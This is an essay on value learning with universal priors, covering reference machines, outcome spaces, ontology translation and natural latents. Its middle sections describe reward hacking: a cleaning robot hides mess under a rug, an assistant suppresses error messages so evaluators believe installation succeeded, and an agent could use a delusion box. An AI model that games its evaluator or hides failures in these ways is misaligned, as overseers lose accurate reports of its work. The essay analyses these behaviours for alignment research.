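Some theorists avoid choosing a machine by accepting only conclusions that hold on every machine, as *Realism about the external world* does for physics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. It proves that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents. This is because a world with several similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents. The result holds on every machine, but the amount of information can vary.

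The convention can't rank two objectives or a value learner's actions. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which each step of that policy is the only optimal action. Booking Northway first is therefore the only optimal choice under one universal prior, and booking the rival first is the only optimal choice under another. An agent that acted only on conclusions shared by all universal priors could not decide which train to book.

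## When the outcome space excludes the true objective

A universal prior covers only objectives defined on the chosen outcome space. A designer can change that space in two ways, both of which can look like just a change of notation. Re-encoding gives each outcome a new description but keeps all the outcomes distinct, and it shifts the prior's weights by a limited amount. Merging gives different outcomes the same description, which can remove the true objective from the prior altogether.

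### Re-encoding outcomes

Suppose one ticket program records each journey by its departure time d and arrival time a, in minutes after midnight, and another records the departure time d and the duration m. Both records contain the same information, because m = a − d, but they make different objectives short. In Python, the scores would be:

| Objective | Record of d and a | Record of d and m |
|---|---|---|
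| Short journey | d-a (3 characters) | -m (2 characters) |
| Early arrival | -a (2 characters) | -d-m (4 characters) |

If each character takes eight bits, the first record gives odds of 256 to one in favor of early arrival, and the second gives odds of 65,536 to one in favor of a short journey.

In general, let f be the function that turns an old record into a new one, and let u be an objective on the old records. The same objective on the new records is u′(y) = u(f⁻¹(y)). A program for u′ can convert the record back with f⁻¹ and then run the program for u, so

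K(u′) ≤ K(u) + K(f⁻¹) + c,

where c is the cost of joining the two programs. In the other direction, K(u) ≤ K(u′) + K(f) + c. The log odds between two objectives can therefore move by at most K(f) + K(f⁻¹) + 2c bits. Both inequalities follow from a rule in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007): applying a computable function to an object adds at most the function's own complexity, up to a constant.

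Re-encoding is a change of reference machine. Given a machine U, let V be the machine that converts each old record with f and then runs the program on U. V is universal because f is reversible, and each objective has the same complexity on V with the old records as on U with the new ones. So Ana's purchases can correct the odds between a short journey and an early arrival, because these two objectives sometimes favour different trains. Neth mentions the encoding problem in a footnote, giving the example that the state of the stock market can be written as bits in many ways. He sets it aside because the choice of machine raises a more direct worry about language.

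The limit is small when f is a subtraction, but it can be very large when f is a lookup table. A table that shuffles a million outcomes at random takes about 18.5 million bits. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* claims only that the universal prior keeps its form, up to a constant factor, when the conversion is simple. It treats a length of 100 as reasonable for a constant, but 100 bits can change the odds between two objectives by a factor of about 10^30.

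### Merging outcomes

Suppose that a function g turns detailed outcomes into records and gives x₁ and x₂ the same record, but the true objective scores x₁ as 1 and x₂ as 0. Every function of the record gives x₁ and x₂ equal scores, so it must be wrong by at least 1/2 about one of them. The translation constant doesn't help, because no machine has a program that computes the true objective from records. The objective therefore has a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise, as with the colour of the sky in Russell's example.

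A zero prior does little harm when a close substitute is available. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives the example of a learner that starts with a uniform prior over the share of ravens that are black. The learner always assigns probability zero to the exact hypothesis "all ravens are black". But after seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, it assigns a probability above 0.9999 to the hypothesis that at least 99 per cent are black, which is good enough for most purposes. The merged objective has no close substitute, since even the nearest function of the record is wrong by half the scale.

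The same paper proves that the universal prior is also stable under many-to-one regrouping, which might seem to solve the problem. Suppose one observer records ravens as black, white or coloured and another only as black or not black. A uniform prior over the shares of the three colours is not uniform over the share of black ravens, whose expected value is a third instead of a half. With a universal prior, the weights of all the detailed hypotheses that agree on the share of black ravens add up to the weight the prior would have given that share directly, up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter add the example of squaring, which merges each number with its negative.

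This theorem is about merging hypotheses, and it works for the ravens because frequencies add up. If 20 per cent of ravens are white and 30 per cent are coloured, then 50 per cent are not black. Scores don't combine this way. If a white raven is worth 1 and a coloured one 0, the value of a non-black raven depends on how many of the non-black ravens are white, which the regrouped record no longer shows. The theorem keeps the weights on the remaining hypotheses consistent, but it can't recover an objective that depends on the lost distinction.

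A designer can also exclude an objective without merging any outcomes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) define a person's ontology as a function that assigns each course of events a strength for every feature on a fixed list. The person's objective is then a weighted sum of these strengths. Suppose the features are "clean" and "quiet", each either 0 or 1, and Ana values a hotel room at 1 if it is both and at 0 otherwise. All four combinations have different records, but no weighted sum matches Ana's values. A room that is only clean or only quiet must score 0, so both weights are 0, and a room with both features also scores 0. A universal prior avoids this problem because a program can combine the recorded features in any computable way, though it can't use a feature that isn't in the record.

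### A room that only looks clean

Suppose Ana buys a cleaning robot whose outcome space records only whether a room looks clean. Her true objective scores a clean room 1 and a dirty one 0. At first the robot cleans the rooms, and 95 per cent of those that look clean are clean, while the other 5 per cent have dirt it missed. A room that looks clean is therefore worth 0.95 on average, and the robot learns this score. The designer subtracts running costs separately. The robot then discovers that it can push the mess under a rug, which costs less than cleaning.

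| Action | How the room looks | Chance that it is clean | Running cost | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean it | Clean | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cover the mess | Clean | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Do nothing | Dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot covers the mess. Soon none of the rooms that look clean are clean, so the same outcome is worth 0 instead of 0.95. If the designer updates the score to 0, the robot stops working, because cleaning and covering both have running costs and no benefit. No other score would make the robot clean, because cleaning and covering lead to the same recorded outcome and covering's running costs are 0.25 lower.

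The 0.95 is a conditional expectation, the average true score of all the outcomes that share a record. If the agent follows policy π, it is

ū_π(y) = E_π[u(x) | g(x) = y],

where x is the detailed outcome and y its record. This is the best available substitute for u in the sense that no other function of the record has a smaller mean squared error under π. Its average under π also equals the true average. But π determines how often each detailed outcome lies behind a given record, so the substitute changes when the agent's behaviour does. A score fitted to one policy can be badly wrong about another, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find policies for which the score is too high.

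*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a formal version of this for systems that learn from human comparisons. The evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected score under that belief. If the training method ignores the evaluator's partial view, then with unlimited comparisons it maximises how good the outcomes look to the evaluator. In one example, an assistant installing software can suppress error messages. An evaluator who sees no message has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours hiding. In the paper's small simulations, behaviour switches where the theory predicts.

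Lang and colleagues also prove that, as an exception, a policy's apparent value always equals its true value if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and updates perfectly. They call these assumptions unrealistic. Even under them, the objective isn't a fixed function of the record, because Ana would have to score the same clean-looking room 0.95 while the robot cleaned and 0 once it started covering.

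Lang and Forré describe a similar case from a 2017 experiment, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand had grasped it.

### Scoring complete histories

A defender of universal priors can reply that the robot's designer chose the wrong outcome space. Dewey's interaction histories also include the agent's actions, so an objective can score each history by the expected value of the hidden outcome given that history. A history in which the robot pushed the mess under the rug scores 0, and one in which it cleaned scores 0.95. After subtracting the running costs, cleaning is worth 0.65 and covering the mess is worth −0.05, so the robot cleans.

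Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes such an objective as

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z),

where h is the history, q₀ is a model of the environment and z is a sequence of the model's hidden states. The sum is again a conditional expectation, but this one doesn't change with the agent's policy. The policy contributes one factor for each action to the joint probability of h and z, and these factors depend only on h. Dividing by the probability of h to get P(z | h) cancels them. The average of u(h) under any policy therefore equals the expected score of the hidden outcome, so u(h) ranks all policies correctly if the model is right. If the history left out the actions, the factors wouldn't cancel and the problem of the clean-looking room would return.

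Hibbard works through a small case in which the environment has three hidden variables, each true or false, that cycle through seven patterns with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also use a "delusion box" that replaces its observations with values it chooses. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had earlier argued that agents with several common kinds of objective based on observations would use such a box. Hibbard proves that his agent won't, because it would then have less information about the third variable and would guess it less accurately. He acknowledges that he has shown this by example and not for a broad class of agents.

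This reply answers the clean-room example. The space of histories still excludes Ana's objective, since the same history can end with a clean room or with one where the robot missed some dirt, and the substitute scores both 0.95. But an agent that maximises expected score only needs to rank its policies correctly, and the substitute ranks them correctly if the model is correct.

### What the world model costs

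The drawback is that the objective now contains a world model. Its program has to include q₀, or a way of deriving it, as well as Ana's preference for clean rooms. Its complexity can be as high as K(u) + K(q₀) plus a constant, while the rival objective "the room looks clean" needs only the last observation. If the world model adds 10,000 bits and Ana's choices are 73.1 per cent reliable, the learner needs about 15,000 comparisons to offset them.

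A designer could reduce this penalty by letting objectives use the learner's own world model without counting the model's length. "The room is clean" would then be short if the model had a variable for clean rooms. But the model's variables would now affect which objectives were short, much as the commands of a programming language do. The designer would also have to find the right variable. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications, such as a description of a person, to match to structures in the model it learns. He admits that a specification may match nothing, or more than one thing. If the model later changes, the objective also has to be translated into a new ontology.

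A frozen model can also be wrong. Suppose it gives a new spray a 90 per cent chance of removing dirt, when the spray only hides the dirt. The robot may discover this and update the model it uses for planning, but the objective would still use the old model and score a sprayed room 0.9.

The designer could instead freeze a prior over many models and let the history update it, so that evidence about the spray would change the score. But some models predict the same observations and differ only in what is hidden. In one, the spray might dissolve dirt, and in another, it might move the dirt to a place that no sensor will ever reach. No history changes the odds between these two models. If the objective weights models by program length, its own reference machine determines those odds, so the objective itself depends on the choice of reference machine.

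*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that an agent's utility function could evolve as the agent moves from learning about its environment to acting in it. It calls the learned model's convergence to the true one "purely theoretical", because the universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times in a trillion years (a Planck time is about 10^(−43) seconds). An agent therefore can't wait for the right model before fixing its objective.

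### When the person sees less than the learner

Even if the outcome space includes the right distinctions, the learner's data may not. Suppose Ana scores rooms by appearance and always believes that a clean-looking room has a 95 per cent chance of being clean and a 5 per cent chance of having its mess under the rug. Her average score for such a room is 0.95, and the learner knows her belief. It can then infer only that

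0.95 × (score of a clean room) + 0.05 × (score of a covered mess) = 0.95.

Scores of 1 and 0 satisfy this equation, as do 0.95 and 0.95. Scores of 0.947 and 1, which make a covered mess slightly better than a clean room, also satisfy it to within rounding. Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly for comparisons between observed outcomes, and show that it can be large enough to make the worst action look best. The broader outcome space gives Ana's true objective a positive prior probability, but the three objectives are observationally equivalent, so the choice of reference machine determines which one is most probable.

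Everitt and Hutter describe a similar gap, in which the agent observes only what its sensor reports, never the principal's original reward. Better data can close the gap in Ana's case. If she lifts the rug once and gives the covered mess a score of 0, the equation fixes the score of a clean room at 1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the available observations linearly span the combinations of features that can occur. Longer observations can help too. Lang and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. Feedback on short and long spells then gives two different equations, enough to determine both scores.

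### Histories that stop

A designer who uses complete histories also has to decide how to treat environment programs that predict observations for a while and then stop. Such a program might give a probability of 0.25 to each of two possible next observations and leave the other 0.5 unassigned. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so the designer can't filter them all out and, as Wyeth and Hutter show, has to decide what the missing probability means.

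In one of their examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the remaining probability goes missing. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value, so always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total. The value of always taking action 2 depends on the interpretation:

| Meaning of the missing probability | Rule | Value of always taking action 2 | Better policy |
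|---|---|---|---|
| The history has ended | No further reward | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Nobody knows what comes next | Assume the lowest possible reward, here 1 per step | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| The forecast was incomplete | Rescale the probabilities to add up to one | 2 | Action 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first value and note that the second is higher. The exact figures for the second and third rows follow from their definitions. The agent's observations are the same throughout, so which policy is better depends only on the designer's interpretation.

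Treating the missing probability as an ending, or death, also requires a score for the ending. The usual rule counts the rewards received up to that point and adds nothing afterwards. Subtracting 3 from every reward wouldn't change the ranking of policies if all histories continued for ever. But with endings, always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the second policy, which is likely to end its history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

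### Objectives that no program can compute

Some objectives on infinite histories have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. They therefore require objectives to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial stretch of the history determines the score to any desired precision. The waiting objective is not continuous, and no program can compute it, because however many steps pass without the action, the score could still be 0 or close to 1.

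A universal prior over computable objectives gives every uncomputable one a weight of zero, whatever the machine and the outcome space. This is often harmless. If the value Ana puts on a minute's delay is an uncomputable number of pence, a program can still match it to any number of decimal places, with each digit adding about 3.3 bits to the program's length. On a finite outcome space, a table can store an approximate score like this for every outcome. Uncomputable objectives are a problem only when no computable one approximates them closely, as with objectives that depend on whether something ever happens in an infinite history.

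A designer could widen the prior to include objectives that a program can approximate from below. The waiting objective would then qualify, since a program can start with a score of 0 and raise it if the agent takes the action. Its negative wouldn't qualify, because approximating it from below would require knowing that the agent will never take the action. The wider prior would therefore give positive weight to an objective but not to its negative. This wouldn't help Ana, because both her wish for fewer changes and its negative are easy to compute.

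## Proposals for carrying an objective from one ontology to another

A designer who states an objective in terms of one model of the world has to decide what it means when the agent adopts a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis if its objective has no clear meaning in the new model. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the movement of atoms determines temperature. A quantum model may not refer to atoms, so an agent that switches to one may be unable to evaluate its objective.

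An objective that scores only the agent's observations, as AIXI's does, avoids an ontological crisis because every model has to predict those observations, whatever its ontology. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate any signal used as a proxy for them. Several researchers have instead proposed ways to translate the objective from one ontology to another.

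### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. A new state's score is then the average of the old states' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

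To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, applies the old table and translates the result back. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀^xφ should be close to T₁^x, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and the same should hold in the other direction. The translated sensor readings should match too. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

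In his example, an agent believes it is standing in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search gives the scores below. The last column gives the scores under the same map for a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

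| New square | Old square under φ | Score for "right end" | Score for "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with the original goal goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits there is a weak argument for the fourth square instead, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

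The middle square has no good counterpart in the old model. Stepping right from it should lead to square 4, but going through the old model and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50. The search also found several local optima, so the translation can depend on where the search starts.

A more serious gap appears when two hidden states behave identically. For example, a coin may lie under a cup that the agent never lifts. Its two states are labelled "heads" and "tails" in the old model, and "shiny side up" and "dull side up" in the new one. A map can pair shiny with either heads or tails and fit perfectly, because neither state ever affects the sensors. An objective that favours heads could therefore favour either side after translation. The names can't be used to decide, because De Blanc requires that the labels of states make no difference.

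De Blanc's criterion doesn't use program length, but it does involve other choices of measure, such as counting every state equally. A designer could reasonably weight states by how often the agent visits them instead. De Blanc also expects a practical agent to hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, which the programmer might specify concisely as a family with adjustable parameters. The programmer would then have to choose that family and its weights.

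A value learner could keep its prior over objectives in the old model and translate each objective with φ without changing its weight. But then it could express only objectives that existed before the discovery. In the corridor, the middle square always scores about the average of its two neighbours, so no old objective translates into a preference for standing exactly in the middle. The learner would assign that preference probability zero, even if someone held it. A fresh universal prior over the five-square model would include it, but its weights would depend on how programs describe the five squares.

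### Matching a description to a learned model

Hibbard's agent matches a specification of the objective to the model it learns, so the objective isn't tied to an old model. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can state the objective directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, an objective of this kind is impossible. The physical world is in between, because designers know it contains things like people and buildings but can't write out a full model. For the objective "1 when John Smith is healthy", the specification might include his name, address and photographs.

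The agent first goes through a training period in which it learns a model from its history h. It adopts the single program q that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where |q| is the program's length in a language the designer has chosen. After training, it matches the specification to that model and starts to pursue the objective.

In Hibbard's example with three true-or-false variables, the agent observes s and v and has to guess r, which the specification describes only as the environment variable the agent doesn't observe. At each step the environment copies the previous value of s into r and the previous value of r into v. Hibbard's language has operations such as "not", "and" and "xor". He argues that the agent will very probably learn the intended rules, partly because a computer search found no equally short alternative that produces the observed cycle.

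This conclusion depends on the language used to write the models. A second model that stores the opposite of r gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the first, but in Hibbard's language it needs two extra "not"s, one to write the variable and one to read it. If the designer instead uses a language for circuits whose memory cells invert whatever they receive, plain copying needs the extra "not"s, so the second model is shorter and the agent adopts it. The specification still matches exactly one unobserved variable, but the agent guesses the opposite of r whenever it would otherwise have guessed correctly.

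A few examples in which the designer knew the value of r would rule out the inverted model. Detailed specifications of people and their health could do the same for many everyday concepts. But the algorithm that matches a specification to a model also needs a way to choose between structures when several fit, and Hibbard does not address that algorithm. Choosing the simplest match would require a measure of simplicity, as does the earlier step of choosing the model.

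### Kosoy's glider maximiser

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015) doesn't require the agent to settle on one model. In her example, an agent lives inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change step by step under fixed rules. The agent wants as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, and cares less about later ones. Kosoy asks how to extend this objective to an agent that doesn't assume it lives in the Game of Life.

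She represents every possible universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and weights the sequences with Solomonoff's prior. An encoding f pairs each history of the grid, including histories that break the rules, with exactly one sequence. To score a sequence, the agent decodes it into a history, counts the gliders among the cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

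Suppose a program P prints a description of our universe, and a program h extracts from it the cells of a Game of Life running on someone's computer. Running P and then h produces a sequence that decodes into that game, and the sequence has considerable weight because both programs are short. The agent therefore has a reason to create gliders on that computer. Kosoy thinks human values have a similar structure, with an innate model of people, their emotions and their relationships in place of the Game of Life. An agent with such values would care about anything that can be decoded simply into the innate model, including biological humans and emulated brains.

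Someone has to choose the encoding f. Kosoy claims that the choice has only a marginal effect, because replacing f with another encoding g is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities by a bounded factor of roughly 2^K, where K is the complexity of converting between the encodings. She compares an encoding that writes live cells as ones, another that writes them as zeros, and a third that derives each cell from all the bits up to that point. She argues that the agent's actions have a similar effect on the number of gliders under all three.

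### Objections to the glider maximiser

A commenter on the post pointed out that 2^K is a large factor. Kosoy replied that differences between reference machines are similar in size and become negligible for agents with large amounts of evidence. The commenter then questioned whether evidence could correct the factor in Kosoy's proposal. In prediction, the factor causes at most about K errors, but in the proposal it changes how much the agent cares about different things, and observations don't bear on that in the same way.

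Kosoy's reply works for uncertainty about which universe the agent lives in, but it doesn't help when the agent already knows everything relevant. Suppose two computers on the same desk are both running the Game of Life. If extracting the first game takes 200 bits and extracting the second takes 210, the agent cares 1,024 times as much about a glider in the first. A different reference machine could reverse the ten-bit difference, and no observation would correct the agent, since it already knows that both games exist. If the games contained people instead of gliders, the agent would care most about those whom a short program can locate.

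The same commenter doubted that the agent would find gliders at all, arguing that a prior that favours short programs will probably favour models of basic physics, which may not contain high-level objects. In that case f would have to find the gliders in the physics, and "most of the work is in defining f." Even if the prior favoured explanations with several levels, they might not be the levels people use. Kosoy answered that the sequences are not the agent's observations and have no fixed relation to any physical description. In her construction, f only converts grids into bits, and programs such as h find the game.

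This is a fair answer for a computer, which stores the cells in a regular pattern. But for human values, the designer has to write down the innate model of people, and the length of the program that finds people in physics then determines how much they count. The commenter suggested giving programs access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life, so that an observer could see where the best predictors use it. To give programs an incentive to use it, the simulator would have to run faster than one they built themselves or supply information unavailable elsewhere. The commenter acknowledged serious flaws in both incentives.

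In another exchange, the commenter argued that someone could design an encoding to control the agent. For almost any simple rule linking what the agent sees to what it does, some encoding only a little longer than the rule will make the agent follow it. Kosoy agreed that the prior over grid histories depends on f, but said that an encoding that causes a silly action is about as complex as a reference machine that causes the same action. This reply is only partly reassuring, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machines can be short when the policy is simple.

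Kosoy also offered a different way to think about the choice of machine. The agent's expected score is a sum of terms

w(x) · u(x),

where w(x) is the prior weight of universe x and u(x) is its score, so only the product affects what the agent does. A machine that doubles the weight of x has the same effect as an objective that doubles its score. Changing the machine can therefore be read as changing the utility function. One commenter concluded that the choice of Solomonoff's prior is as arbitrary as the choice of a utility function. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which machine is correct independently of anyone's values, and a designer who picks a machine for convenience is also setting part of the objective.

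### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates its own objective from an old model to a new one, but a value learner has to translate a person's objective into its own model without being able to read the person's model directly. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He treats a person as an ideal Bayesian reasoner whose model contains many latent variables, which are things the person infers rather than observes, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People's values depend on these variables, and they also depend on the actual state of the world rather than the person's estimate of it. For example, people want their friends to be happy, not merely to look happy.

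The learner therefore needs to know which things in the world, or in its own model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Some variables have no counterpart, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. The learner may predict the world badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

An AI that asks people for their opinions still faces this problem. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but can't react to killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but people can judge only actions that fit their model of the world. A premodern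 person's model, for example, would not have included genetic engineering.

A person's behaviour doesn't reveal everything they value, even when they make no mistakes. Their choices depend on their estimates, so the choices don't show how they would value an error in those estimates. Nor do the choices show how much they care about strangers whose lives they can't affect.

The person's world model is thus a third unknown, in addition to the planner and the objective. Suppose Ana leaves a lamp on every night. She may believe that it comforts her grandmother's ghost, or she may just like the light. If someone persuaded her that there were no ghosts, her next choice might show which explanation is right. If her belief about ghosts never changes, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and their odds under a universal prior depend on the reference machine.

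### Valuing computations

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* assigns value to computations, which avoids having to map physical objects to valued ones. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, a way to analyse learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Such a learner uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by the worst case.

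Kosoy and Appel start from a problem with agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses predict observations. The laws of physics don't single out an observer, so to predict what a camera will record, a hypothesis also needs a bridge rule that says where the agent is and how physical states produce its observations. This rule can be longer than the laws themselves. Defining hypotheses over observations also changes which ones are simple. "Every pixel turns black" is a short description of an observation, so a hypothesis needs little extra length to say that the world behaves differently after that. Such an agent might take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera changes physics.

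They argue that a map from physical states to an ontology of values would have the same fault, since it is another bridge rule. With little added complexity, a hypothesis containing such a map could say, for instance, that a constant of nature doubles once all paperclips are red. The objection applies to de Blanc's φ if φ is part of each hypothesis.

In this construction, every hypothesis has its own set of physical states, along with a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs. A procedure called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if its output affects the physical state. The objective depends only on what programs output and which ones run. Since these have the same meaning under every hypothesis, the agent can discard the physical states and average across hypotheses with different ontologies.

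The glider maximiser's objective contains a program that computes how the grid evolves. A stretch of Game of Life history counts if the universe runs the computations that produce it. The designer of an agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines diamonds, perhaps by their chemical properties or molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel note that two such definitions may agree in our universe but differ in others, and that neither is the single right choice. They expect human values to work similarly, with a "theory of people" in place of the theory of physics.

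This removes the need to translate the objective separately for every physical theory, but the agent still needs a prior over hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel list a natural version of Solomonoff's prior for physicalist hypotheses as an open problem. They also list uncertainty about the loss function, which a value learner needs.

Universality doesn't make the old and new priors interchangeable either. To express the physicalist prior, an AIXI-like agent would have to include a physicalist agent's source code in a hypothesis. Highly intelligent AIXI-like agents therefore assign physicalism a small prior probability and need a lot of data to learn it. A physicalist agent would have similar difficulty expressing the AIXI-like prior.

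The original theory also restricted which objectives an agent could have. Its monotonicity requirement meant that running more computations in the universe could never make an outcome worse. The destruction of everything that matters was therefore always the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that people seem to have preferences that violate this requirement, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. A value learner limited to monotonic objectives would assign those preferences zero probability. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

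### Natural latents

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on conditions under which a translation must exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. They prove a guarantee that rests on three conditions:

- Agreement: both agents give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
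- Mediation: each agent's latent explains every connection between X₁ and X₂, so the two are independent once the latent is known.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the first agent's latent, and so is X₂.

If the first two conditions hold, redundancy is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the first agent's latent is a function of whatever latent the second agent uses. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

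Ana's idea of a strike day is an example. Let X₁ be the departure board at her home station and X₂ the board at Crewe. Either board alone shows that there is a strike, because nearly every train on it is cancelled. If nothing else connects the boards, they are independent given whether there is a strike. The ticket program may have no variable for strikes and track how many drivers are at work instead. But if that number explains everything the boards have in common, it must also determine whether there is a strike, because both boards carry that information.

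Redundancy is necessary because the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent. X₁ qualifies because it trivially explains every connection between X₁ and X₂. A guarantee that covers this case requires the first agent's latent to be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of their theorem. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. Unless the bias is close to one half, both batches almost always have the same majority. After seeing one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority is 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that anyone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium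 is another example, because any moderately large region of the gas gives nearly the same reading.

Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a related result in an update to the online post of *Natural Latents*. They had believed that whenever an approximate latent with some randomness of its own met the conditions, a deterministic one did too, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof. The question remains open.

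### Whether human values meet the conditions

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that people express their values in terms of their own high-level concepts, so a system meant to pursue those values must connect its goals to matching concepts of its own. Many everyday concepts are good candidates for natural latents. For example, two photographs of a tree taken a year apart both show that it is a tree. Wentworth and Lorell also cite indirect evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret.

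Other things people care about leave too few traces. If a stranger is unhappy and never shows it, no two observations each reveal the unhappiness. The same is true of the happiness of ghosts. In such cases the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will have a suitable concept, though a particular learner might. Redundancy can also depend on how one divides the world. One can tell whether Ana's carriage is quiet from either half of her journey, but not from a different carriage. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on at least one division that works.

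They also assume exact agreement about the observations and allow for approximation errors only in mediation and redundancy. A learner that is useful because it predicts better than Ana will disagree with her about many things. The agreement need only cover X₁ and X₂, so it may nearly hold in familiar parts of the world. It is least likely to hold for unfamiliar technology, where Ana would most need the learner to understand what she wants.

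The learner's actions can also undermine the conditions. While the cleaning robot only cleans, the look of a room in the morning and its smell in the evening may each reveal whether the room is clean. Once the robot starts pushing mess under the rug, the look of the room no longer reveals this. Even a small average uncertainty can matter. An average of 0.06 bits is compatible with a translation that is certain 94 per cent of the time and no better than a coin toss in the other 6 per cent, and an agent that searches for high scores may seek out those cases.

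Program length doesn't appear in any of the three conditions, so the guarantee is the same on every reference machine. It ensures that the learner's concepts contain enough information to express Ana's, which prevents the merging of outcomes that can remove her objective from the prior. But the theorem proves only that some function f maps the learner's latent to hers, and doesn't limit the length of the program that computes f. If f takes 1,000 bits in the learner's language, her objective may need up to about 1,000 bits more than rivals that use the learner's concepts directly. The conditions also don't determine whether she likes or dislikes what the latent describes, so a learner that knows exactly what Ana means by a strike day still needs some other reason to believe that she would rather not travel on one.

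## Measured differences between languages, set against preference data

Kolmogorov expected complexity to differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable machines. Programmers have since written short interpreters to check this for a few languages, and researchers have run trillions of tiny programs to see whether different kinds of machine favour the same outputs. The resulting figures are small compared with the number of comparisons in a public preference dataset, but they don't include the length of the definitions that an objective about people would need.

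### How short an interpreter can be

John Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language he invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple, concrete definition. Lambda calculus is a notation for computation in which everything is a function. Tromp builds programs from three codes: 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero refers to an input. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010, which is four bits long.

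The universal machine for this language, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits. The programmer Justine (2022) gives 21.25 bytes, or 170 bits, for a self-interpreter on her own implementation. Both numbers are upper bounds on the shortest possible length, since each is the length of a program someone has written.

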